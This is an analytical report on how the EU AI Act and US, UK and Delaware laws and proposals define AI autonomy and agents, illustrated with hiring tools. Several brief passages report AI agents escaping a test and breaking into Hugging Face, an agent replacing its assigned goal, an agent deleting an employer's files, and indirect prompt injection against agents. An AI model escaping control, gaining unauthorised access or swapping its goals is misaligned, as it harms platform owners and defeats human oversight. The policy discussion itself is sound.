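The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 51, such a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation, which Nannini and colleagues give as 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

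A model's autonomy can affect whether it is designated as posing systemic risk under the AI Act. The criteria in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the model's size, data and training computation. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, they also include its "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access. The Commission states in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The provider of a designated model must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's autonomous capabilities.

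It is not obvious how a model can have a level of autonomy, because a language model by itself only produces output. A developer who builds a hiring agent on it decides whether the agent can send emails and whether a recruiter must approve them. The same model could summarise CVs in one product and reject applicants in another.

In Annex XIII, "level of autonomy" makes most sense as a capability: how much the model could do alone if someone gave it tools and permission. In Article 14(3), it describes a particular system. If a model provider adds an approval step to its own app, the app may become less autonomous, but the model's capability is unchanged because other developers can still build agents without that step.

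### Exempting narrow and preparatory tasks

A system in a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions in the European Commission's *Article 6*. The Commission says in its draft guidelines that these conditions are exhaustive and must be read narrowly. The hiring examples in the table apply the Commission's explanations.

| Condition | Probably exempt | Not exempt |
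|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Removing duplicate applications | Scoring or ranking applications |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging a contradiction in a recruiter's completed report | Replacing the recruiter's conclusion |
| Detecting departures from past decisions | Showing that a finished shortlist departs from the firm's usual pattern, for a person to review | Proposing a new shortlist based on that pattern |
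| Preparatory task | Giving the recruiter the relevant employment rules | Recommending whom to interview |

These conditions measure a system's influence on a decision rather than its independence. A program that removes duplicate applications every night unsupervised is highly autonomous in the AI Act's sense, yet it can be exempt. A tool that suggests a score while a recruiter reads each CV is much less autonomous, but it cannot be exempt because the score evaluates the applicant.

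A system that profiles people is not exempt, even if it meets one of the conditions. The European Commission gives the example of a system that checks recruitment decisions for departures from company policy and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It could meet the third condition, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling requires assessing or predicting something about the person.

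A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system, and show the documents to a national authority on request. The provider avoids the main high-risk duties, including those in Article 14, so an incorrect self-assessment could leave a system with no legally required oversight design.

### Driving levels and user roles

The AI Act has no scale of autonomy, so two providers could assign the same tool different levels of autonomy and both claim to comply. Scales from other fields could make their claims comparable.

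SAE's levels of driving automation, which the ISO automation scale resembles, run from 0 to 5. In Cihon and colleagues' summary, the car only assists with steering or speed at levels 1 and 2. At level 3 it drives itself, with a human as the fallback. At level 4 the system provides its own fallback, and at level 5 it can do so in any environment.

The need for human attention falls as the level of autonomy rises. A level 2 car needs a driver who watches the road constantly, while a level 4 car does not. This seems to contradict Article 14(3), under which more autonomy should presumably bring stronger oversight measures, but the two are consistent if "stronger" refers to the safeguards as a whole. When nobody watches each action, the provider must compensate with testing, limits on what the system may do and a reliable way to stop it. AESIA similarly says that systems people can oversee less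 need more demanding checks and governance.

The levels of driving automation do not transfer well to hiring. Driving is one task with an obvious fallback, which is to take the wheel or stop safely. A ranking tool that wrongly rejects an applicant does not cause an emergency, and the recruiter may never learn of the mistake. But the employer has days to correct it, while a driver may have only seconds.

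*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the user's role. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from an agent's capability, so a developer can give a very capable agent little autonomy.

| User's role | What the agent does | Example in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when the user asks | A recruiter asks for a summary of one CV |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | The recruiter and the agent divide the applications and correct each other |
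| Consultant | Leads, but asks for the user's views | The agent drafts a shortlist and asks how much a degree matters |
| Approver | Asks for consent to risky or specified actions | The agent asks before it sends rejections |
| Observer | Works alone while the user can watch and stop it | The agent sends rejections, and the recruiter reads the log |

These roles suit Article 14 better than the driving levels do, because they describe what a person is there to do. The observer role may be a problem for providers, however. Article 14(4) calls for the ability to override or reverse output where appropriate, and an observer who can only stop the agent may be unable to reverse a rejection.

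A person's formal role can differ from what they do. A recruiter who approves rejections without reading the applications is formally an approver, but the agent in effect works alone. An agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different actions. It might book interviews freely but need consent for rejections. A provider that reported only the average level would hide the level for the action that matters most.

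### Reading autonomy from code

Cihon and colleagues tried to measure autonomy without running the agent. They inspected the orchestration code, which connects a language model to its tools and controls when it acts. This avoids the cost and danger of running an unfamiliar agent, and an authority with access to the code could in principle check many agents this way.

The pilot covered ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers scored each application on five attributes, using three levels for each attribute. Some scores depended on a single setting, such as AutoGen's parameter for human input, which a developer can set to "always", "terminate" (the agent consults the user about when to stop) or "never".

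To measure how well the raters agreed, Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The overall value was 0.64, which they call substantial, but it varied widely between attributes.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest autonomy | κ |
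|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent can take | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment it can reach | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration of its steps | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The counts come from the paper's results table, which conflicts with its text on observability. The raters agreed fairly well on human involvement, but people in CSET's survey found autonomy harder to classify than impact. This difference is probably due to the explicit setting in the code.

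Even so, the setting can be misleading. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as each having one sub-agent that involves a person and others that work without one. Yet Dream Team has the highest autonomy score for human involvement and GraphRAG has the lowest. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after several searches, and conclude that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

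A provider that used the combined score as its "level of autonomy" under Article 14(3) would also count some of the risk twice. Two of the five attributes, actions and environment, concern the agent's possible impact, and Article 14(3) already lists risk separately from autonomy. The attributes on oversight are closer to the AI Act's meaning of autonomy.

Code inspection works best for measures that the provider builds in. It cannot show whether a recruiter reads the morning sample, or whether people approve everything without looking. It did show that defaults matter, since most developers kept AutoGen's settings for human oversight. Composio was an exception on security, and consistently ran code outside the protected environment that AutoGen provides by default.

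### How much autonomy people give agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, analysed 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. The study also analysed sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, where the company could follow the work from start to finish.

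The median uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of stretches rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may have begun to trust the agent with larger tasks, and the product also improved.

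Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

This explanation is plausible, but the figures do not prove it. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who used the product 750 times may also have been more trusting from the start. An interruption shows that a user was paying attention at that moment, but they may still have missed important mistakes.

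Anthropic had Claude score each action by its customers' agents from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Automated checks of whether a computer system was running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These examples support Article 14(3)'s separate treatment of risk and autonomy, because a provider that looked only at autonomy would put its strongest safeguards on the less risky task.

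About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). The shares with human involvement are probably too high, since Claude sometimes identified it where there was none. The data also come from one company. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result, whereas a recruiter cannot test whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

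Anthropic contrasts these results with METR's measure of capability, by which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks. METR's figure is the time a person would need for a task, so it is not comparable with minutes of actual running time. It is closer to the Annex XIII criteria for models, while Anthropic's figures are closer to the Article 14(3) requirements for systems.

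### When users and settings change the level

Anthropic concludes that autonomy depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises it, so it is not a fixed property of a model or system. If that is right, nobody can determine the level of autonomy from the product alone before it is sold, yet Article 14(3) requires the provider to match its oversight measures to that level before sale.

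A provider can deal with this by treating the level of autonomy as a range. Depending on a setting, the ranking tool might do anything from suggesting a score to sending rejections overnight. The provider could make the cautious setting the default, require a trained administrator to change it, and switch on the email delay and the daily sample whenever automatic rejection is active, so that the measures match the tool's actual autonomy. The provider still could not control a recruiter who stops reading, so the employer's own duty to assign competent people to oversight remains necessary.

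Anthropic also argues that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action, because that would slow the work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, but its argument fits the earlier evidence on human review, which suggests that a person who approves everything may check very little. Article 14 already lets providers choose monitoring over step-by-step approval. In hiring, though, applicants may never find out that they have reason to complain, so requiring approval before a rejection has an advantage that Anthropic's programming data cannot capture.

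### Vehicles and machines that nobody watches

Sector-specific laws can replace the scale with a single test of whether a person is monitoring the system. Under section 1 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

A car that steers itself while the driver watches the road is therefore not travelling autonomously, though it easily meets the AI Act's autonomy condition. The same applies if the person watching sits in a control room, ready to brake. If control room staff respond only when a stranded vehicle sends a request for help, the vehicle probably is travelling autonomously.

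A vehicle passes the UK's self-driving test only if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. A car with simple steering assistance therefore fails the test even if its driver falls asleep and leaves it unmonitored. The distinction affects liability, because when an authorised vehicle drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, and the company behind the authorisation is responsible.

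Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, "autonomous mobile machinery" is machinery that does not need an operator's permanent attention, even if someone is watching it constantly. The regulation also provides for a supervisor, who watches from a distance some of the time, receives alerts and can stop the machine. A driverless forklift therefore remains autonomous while its supervisor watches it. Under the UK test, by contrast, a vehicle stops travelling autonomously once someone monitors it closely enough to intervene immediately.

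Lawmakers could adapt the UK test to hiring by asking whether a competent person checks each rejection before it takes effect. This would be easier to apply than a five-level scale, and an employer's logs would provide some of the evidence. But while "immediate" has a natural meaning on a road, where a late reaction can cause a crash, lawmakers would have to set the deadline in hiring, perhaps when the rejection email goes out or when the employer fills the post. The earlier deadline would protect applicants better, since rejected applicants may take another job before anyone corrects the mistake.

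## Definitions written for AI agents

The UK has a separate legal test for vehicles that drive without a person monitoring them. Some lawmakers want a similar test for AI agents, but the European Commission sees no need for one. A US Senate proposal defines agents mainly to grant access to online platforms, and a Delaware proposal defines them mainly to allow a new kind of company. California and the UK's regulators focus on who is responsible for harm, and for that purpose it matters little whether the software is an agent.

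### The European Commission's answer

In its 2026 answer on agents, the European Commission says that the AI Act does not define "AI agent" and that people use the term for different things. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission concludes that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents, and that the rules for both apply to them.

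The Commission is right that Article 3(1) covers agents. An agent that reads applications, drafts a shortlist and emails candidates clearly infers how to produce its outputs, so its provider could hardly argue otherwise. It is less certain whether the existing duties suit agents, and the Commission calls its own views preliminary. It has invited tenders for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

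The Commission gives a minimum description that it believes most people accept, in which an agent receives and processes input from its environment, then takes actions that may affect that environment. This description also fits a thermostat, so it would be a poor test of which systems a law covers.

Even without a definition, the Commission has written guidance specifically for agents. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) describes the July 2026 additions. Agents that can interact with people while carrying out tasks must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people directly, it must design the agent to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. A hiring agent that emails an applicant's former manager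 for a reference would have to identify itself as AI and name the employer.

The Commission also applies the Act's rule on marking generated content to agents, but only where people can perceive the result. An agent's intermediate processing does not need a mark.

Naming the employer goes further than Article 50(1) of the Act, which requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The former manager has good reason to want the name, since without it they have nobody to complain to. But guidelines cannot add a duty to the Act, and a provider could argue that disclosing that the agent is an AI was enough. EU lawmakers could settle this by amending Article 50 to require the employer's name as well, without defining agents.

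### The OECD's two terms

The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published in February 2026, identifies the features that existing definitions of agents mention most often and maps them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. An article on the OECD's website, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, summarises the findings and distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI". The table arranges the article's descriptions of the two terms by the elements of the OECD definition.

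| Element | AI agents | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Specific goals | Complex objectives, pursued over extended periods |
| Environment | Physical or virtual | More open-ended and less predictable |
| Outputs | Actions, using tools as needed | Actions by several agents that divide up tasks and work together |
| Autonomy | "a degree of autonomy" | Minimal human supervision |
| Adaptiveness | Adapts to changing inputs and contexts | No separate description |

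Nearly every feature of an agent has a counterpart in the general definition, which supports the Commission's view that agents are a kind of AI system. But adaptiveness matches only loosely. An agent that finds one hotel full and tries another has adapted to its context but has not necessarily learned anything, so it may not be adaptive in the AI Act's sense.

The OECD's description of "agentic AI" combines ideas that other texts keep apart. Minimal supervision is close to autonomy in the AI Act's sense, and the reference to unpredictable environments resembles section 238(g) in the United States. The length of the work is a new element. A system can have some of these features without the others. For example, six agents might process invoices overnight in a closed accounting system, unsupervised but in a very predictable environment. The OECD's description leaves unclear whether they count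 as agentic AI.

The number of agents would be a particularly weak legal criterion, because a developer can often build the same product as six agents with one task each or as one agent with six tasks. If a law put heavier duties on "agentic AI", some developers would describe their agents as a single agent to avoid those duties.

The OECD aims to create a shared vocabulary and does not propose these descriptions as law. The article suggests that later work could sort systems for policy purposes by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact.

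### NIST's narrower description

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), NIST asked developers and researchers how to make agents secure. The notice created no duties, and comments closed in March. But NIST had to specify which systems it wanted to hear about, and its description is more exact than the OECD's.

According to NIST, an agent system contains at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The system can plan and take "a range of discretionary actions". NIST limited its request to systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It generally excluded chatbots and systems that look up documents before answering, unless they are set up to act autonomously.

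Many products that the AI Act covers would therefore fall outside NIST's description.

| System | EU definition | NIST's description | Reason for NIST's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tool that only ranks applicants | Covered | Excluded | It takes no discretionary actions |
| Chatbot that answers questions from a staff handbook | Covered | Excluded | It answers but does not act |
| Trained camera system that pushes cracked tiles off a belt | Covered | Excluded | It has no generative model and no range of actions |
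| Share-trading program that learned by trial and error | Covered | Excluded | It has no generative model, although it chooses its own trades |
| Agent built on a language model that books interviews and sends rejections | Covered | Included | It meets every part of the description |

The trading program shows the drawback of naming a technique in a definition. It can do lasting damage by its own choices, perhaps more than the hiring agent can. NIST had a reason to leave it out, because the notice concentrates on risks that come from the models inside agents, such as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A program that reads only share prices isn't open to that attack. But the same exclusion would be arbitrary in a law about financial harm.

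NIST leaves chatbots out of its description of AI agents, so it cannot be using "autonomously" in the AI Act's sense. A chatbot composes its answers without human involvement, which easily meets the Act's autonomy condition. NIST seems to mean, more narrowly, that a system selects and carries out actions.

The test of lasting outside changes also depends on where the system ends. Suppose an agent marks an applicant as rejected in a database. If the vendor supplies the database as part of the agent system, the change is internal. If the employer runs the database separately, the same entry is an outside change. A rejection email counts as an outside change in both cases. Lawmakers who borrowed this test would be better off naming effects like the email than relying on the system's boundary.

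### Senator Warner's registry

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a June 2026 discussion draft of a US bill, defines agents without referring to autonomy. It covers a "custodial user agent", a software-based agent that a user has "expressly authorized" to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it has more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States.

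The draft takes its definition of artificial intelligence from 15 U.S.C. 9401 but does not require a custodial user agent to meet it. A simple script that cancels unwanted subscriptions might therefore qualify as one, if its user authorised it properly.

Users would gain the right to have an agent shop, post and change settings for them on the same terms as they could themselves. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Under the draft, an agent must:

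- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request
- use personal data only for the delegated service, and never for advertising or profiling
- hand its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission

Users cannot waive these duties. Several of them would make no sense for a spam filter or a ranking tool, which do not act for a particular person and have no authority to hand over.

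The draft places the duties on the agent, although software cannot pay a fine. It requires the provider to take reasonable measures to keep the agent compliant, and attributes the agent's violations to the provider if they form "a pattern or practice". A provider that took reasonable precautions might therefore not face a penalty for a single disastrous purchase.

The bill also does not decide who bears the loss from such a purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The law firm adds that the bill does not resolve when an agent can legally bind its user to a contract.

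Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, the same day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He cited the incident in support of the bill, which Davis Wright Tremaine lists as pending before the Senate's commerce committee. But the June draft's definition of custodial user agents would not have covered those agents, because they had escaped from a test and no user had authorised them to deal with the platform. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes the registry as one for "trusted AI agents", and the definition suits that purpose better than controlling dangerous agents.

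### Delaware's company run by an agent

Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, is considering a legal entity managed by an AI agent. The draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), calls it an artificial intelligence company (AIC). Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, expected legislators to introduce the bill in 2027.

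The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, "makes autonomous decisions" and acts to achieve "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". Unlike Warner's definition, this one depends on how independently the software works.

The words "predetermined goals" fit poorly with other descriptions of agents, such as a common definition quoted by Tech Policy Press, under which agents "set and update goals". That definition is much closer to the ISO meaning of autonomy. Like "human-defined objectives" in the ISO standard, "predetermined goals" might exclude an agent that replaced its goal with one of its own, just when the people dealing with the company most needed the law's protection. The draft would be clearer without "predetermined".

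The condition on supervision may also discourage owners from watching their agents. An AIC's single owner is not liable for the company's acts merely as its owner or under agency law, provided the company had adequate capital at the time. An owner who had an employee check every contract before the agent signed it would be supervising routinely, so the software might no longer qualify as an agent, which would leave the company without the manager it needs. Occasional checks would probably not disqualify it.

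Owners would still have some reason to watch what the company does, because they remain liable if they use it for fraud or wilful violations of law, or let it do business they should have known was outside its stated purpose.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft handles state of mind more successfully. Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or intended, and a company could object that software does neither. The draft presumes that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

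In Fortune (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai support the AIC, arguing that a separate entity gives responsibility and damages a "defined target". Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework. Jenkins (2026), on a website for corporate lawyers, asks why anyone would want an entity designed to protect the owners of a dangerous AI from liability, and cites a law professor who doubts it would even protect them.

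During a trial of up to two years, an AIC could test its service only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, not an individual. For example, it could screen applications for an employer but could not sell career advice to job-seekers. The employer would receive a list of disclosures, including one about the owner's protection from liability, but the rejected applicants would not. A successful claim against the AIC could be worth no more than the company's assets. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum capital, so nobody yet knows how much protection those assets would provide.

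### Responsibility whatever the agent's autonomy

A developer or user of an agent might try to escape liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself. California's Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from claiming in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

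The law does not define "autonomously", and it hardly needs to, because the argument fails as a defence whether a defendant means that nobody was watching the agent, that the agent changed its goal or that it learned something new. Lawyers therefore do not have to agree on which systems are autonomous.

The law's definition of AI could cause more trouble because it uses California's phrase "varies in its level of autonomy", which read literally excludes a tool that always works in the same way. But a court would probably be unsympathetic to a defendant who relied on this reading. The defendant would be arguing that its tool was not AI because its autonomy never varied, and also that the tool had caused the harm autonomously.

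The California Civil Code still lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. If a hiring agent deletes an employer's files, the vendor may not defend itself by saying that the agent acted independently, but it may show that the employer ignored instructions and gave the agent an administrator's password. It may also argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen the deletion. Autonomy, in the sense of unpredictable behaviour, can therefore still influence a case through arguments about foreseeability. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

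In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reaches a similar result through existing consumer law. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (CMA, March 2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses refunds, the shop has broken the law. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA also wants a person to actively check that the agent's decisions are correct, but these checks do not shift responsibility away from the business.

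The comparison with employees is imperfect, since employers are not always liable under English law when staff act for their own purposes. The CMA mentions no such exception for AI agents, so a business may find it harder to avoid liability for its software than for its staff.

The guidance concerns agents that businesses use to deal with customers. Personal agents, which work for the customer, raise different problems because a mistaken order may harm the person who gave the instructions. On 30 October 2026 the CMA and the UK's regulators for finance, data protection and communications, which cooperate through the DRCF, issued a joint statement on personal agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). It explains how existing legal frameworks already apply to these agents. The DRCF (2026) letter on personal AI agents, sent to ministers on 16 November, sets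 out what the regulators expect of firms that bring them to market.

In an earlier paper on the future of agentic AI, the four DRCF regulators give a working description of it as systems that assess goals, plan workflows and carry out actions autonomously. A firm's responsibility under the CMA's guidance does not depend on whether its product fits this description.

Barring defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as an excuse does not guarantee that someone will pay for the harm. Rossini (2026, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*) argues that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of models. California's law, for example, removes one defence without creating a new ground for suing. A person harmed by a hiring agent must still prove a claim against the company that trained the underlying model, and that company can point out that someone else gave the model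 its tools and permissions.

### Whether agents need their own definition

The argument for a separate definition is that some duties suit agents and little else. For example, someone who delegates shopping to software needs a way to withdraw permission, a record of what the software bought and control over whether it passes the job to another agent. A general definition of AI covers the software but does not supply these rules. Warner's draft includes them, and providers can tell from its definition when they apply.

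However, definitions of agents may quickly become obsolete. NIST's description assumes a model with separate scaffolding software around it. If developers build planning and tool use into the model itself, the description may fit poorly even though the product does the same work. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, a committee would recommend updates to the state's AI definitions. That is sensible for a temporary trial, but amending a permanent law takes longer.

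Providers may also change a product's label, or a minor feature, to avoid duties. Suppose a law imposed costly duties on agents as Delaware defines them. A vendor could add a button that a recruiter must press every morning and describe this as routine supervision. If the law used NIST's description instead, the vendor could replace the agent's free choice of actions with a fixed sequence of steps and claim that none was discretionary. In both cases, job applicants would face much the same risk as before.

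The incentive reverses when the definition brings a benefit. A provider wants its product to count as a custodial user agent because registration gives it access to the platforms, and an owner wants its software to count as an "AI agent" because that makes the AIC possible. The danger is then that they will claim the status for ordinary software, which an authority can check when it receives the application. Warner's bill weakens the incentive to register because, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, it does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user. A provider who disliked the duties could build that kind of agent and avoid registering.

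A separate definition is therefore most useful where a law grants a right or a legal status, since the authority has to know who may receive it. Where a law only imposes duties, lawmakers can usually attach them to what the software does. For example, they could require any AI system that contacts a person on someone else's behalf to say who that is. This rule would cover the hiring agent, a chatbot that makes calls for a bank, and future products. A vendor could not avoid it by calling its product an "assistant".

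Such a rule would also cover trivial messages, such as a delivery notice that an AI system writes for a shop, but the shop could comply by adding one line of text. More burdensome duties, such as keeping real-time records, would need a higher threshold. Lawmakers could apply them when a system spends money, signs contracts or deletes other people's data. They would still have to set a spending threshold, but an authority could use payment records to check whether a system had reached it, without first deciding whether the software was an agent.

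## Six systems tested against each definition

The AI Act covers an agent that pays refunds, whether or not an employee approves each refund. For other software, a small change in its design or use can determine whether a law applies. Testing six systems against five wordings shows where the definitions differ and that little of the difference comes from the word "autonomy".

### The systems and the results

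- Benefits calculator: a council's program applies rules that staff wrote by hand, and pays or refuses claims without anyone checking.
- Credit score: a credit agency calculates it by logistic regression from data on past loans, and lenders refuse almost everyone with a poor score.
- CV ranker: a trained model orders job applicants, and a recruiter reviews the list.
- Image classifier: a frozen neural network marks suspected tumours, and a doctor examines every scan before making a diagnosis.
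- Recommender: a music app keeps learning from what each listener plays.
- Refund agent: an online shop's agent, which runs on a language model, notices late deliveries and refunds customers without anyone asking it to.

The ISO column is based on a hypothetical law that covers only systems able to change their own goal or intended domain of use, because none of these laws uses the ISO meaning of autonomy as a coverage test. The definition that doesn't mention autonomy comes from Texas's House Bill 149. In the GDPR column, "covered" means that Article 22 applies to the decisions. The other columns show whether each system fits the definition's wording, regardless of which organisations the law binds.

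| System | EU AI Act | Section 238(g) | ISO autonomy (hypothetical) | "Solely automated" (GDPR) | Without autonomy (Texas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits calculator | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Covered | Arguable |
| Credit score | Arguable | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| CV ranker | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Arguable | Covered |
| Image classifier | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
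| Recommender | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Refund agent | Covered | Covered | Arguable | Arguable | Covered |

The EU and Texas columns differ only for the benefits calculator and the credit score. Both differences come from the EU texts' exclusion of ordinary software, not from autonomy. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, similarly concludes that autonomy cannot distinguish AI from other software if it only means automation. A strict autonomy condition like ISO's, by contrast, would exclude at least five of the six systems.

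### Why some results are arguable

The benefits calculator might meet section 238(g) because one part of the definition covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like cognition, and a caseworker applying the rules by hand would have to think. But long division by hand also requires thought, and Congress is very unlikely to have meant to include pocket calculators. For most federal agencies, the White House budget office's exclusion of software that follows only human-defined rules would rule out the benefits calculator.

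In Texas, the doubt about the calculator concerns the word "infers". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, a paper on the safety of automated driving, argue that any sufficiently complex rule-based system can be considered to infer predictions or make decisions under the EU's wording. But recital 12 of the AI Act excludes rules that only people wrote. The Texas definition uses the same verb and has no such recital, so the argument is stronger there. Nolte and colleagues prefer a definition from ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, in which an AI model produces its results "without being completely defined by human knowledge". That wording would exclude the calculator and include the credit score.

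For the CV ranker, the GDPR result is arguable because the recruiter may review every application or only the top of the list.

No human takes part in the refund agent's decisions, so the open question under the GDPR is whether those decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect on people. Schuett quotes the European data-protection authorities' definition of a legal effect as any impact on a person's legal status or rights. A similarly significant effect is an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, such as their finances or access to health services. A £10 goodwill payment has neither effect. But if the agent also refuses refunds, it may deny customers money they are legally entitled to.

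The agent's classification under the ISO meaning depends on whether sub-goals count as goals, because issuing refunds that nobody requested may only be a means to the shop's goal of satisfying customers.

### Two nearly identical credit scores

The credit score is the hardest case under the AI Act. Logistic regression turns details such as income and late payments, x₁ to xₙ, into a probability of default:

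P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

People choose the form of this equation, and the data determine only the weights, w, and the constant, b. Whether that counts as inference depends on how much the data must contribute. Poretschkin distinguishes five levels.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules |
| 1 | Numbers in a fixed formula | Plain logistic regression |
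| 2 | A choice among fixed alternatives | Automatic selection of variables |
| 3 | The structure of the model | Decision trees |
| 4 | The features the model works with | Deep neural networks |

Poretschkin places level 0 outside the Act's definition and levels 3 and 4 inside it, but finds levels 1 and 2 unclear. The study illustrates this with two scorecards built from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For the first, an algorithm divided incomes and other details into bands and chose the variables, which puts the scorecard at level 3. For the second, people made those choices and the data determined only the weights, which puts it at level 1.

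The scorecards performed almost equally well. If one picks a borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the automated scorecard ranks the pair correctly 85.2% of the time, and the manual one 85.0%. Both treat payments that were 30 to 59 days late in nearly the same way:

| Late payments | Points, automated | Points, manual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| One | −13 | −14 |
| Two or more | −28 | −29 |

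If the threshold is above level 1, the Act covers the automated scorecard but not the manual one, though borrowers would hardly notice the difference. An expert could take the automated scorecard outside the Act by replacing all its bands with hand-made ones. In Poretschkin's view, merging two similar bands would not be enough. Human involvement in building a system could therefore affect coverage, although a reviewer's involvement in its use cannot.

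The Act probably covers both scorecards, because Recital 12 refers to deriving "models or algorithms" from data, and even the manual scorecard's weights come from data. Lenders could still dispute this by citing the European Commission's unclear passage on logistic regression.

Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, met the same difficulty with a real medical tool that uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire. Researchers chose the variables, and the weights stay fixed after training. The tool clearly met four of the definition's seven elements and lacked adaptiveness, which is optional. The analysis left autonomy and inference unresolved, because the tool showed both in training but little or none of either in use.

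The frozen image classifier also applies fixed numbers to each new scan, and the Commission counts such systems as AI. A test that looked only at use would exclude most trained models. This weakens a possible argument, noted by Villalobos-Quesada, that a product law should give more weight to how a system behaves once it is on the market. There is also less reason to doubt the tool's autonomy than its ability to infer. Villalobos-Quesada treats the need for a user to start each calculation as evidence against autonomy, but the Commission accepts systems that depend on a person for their input.

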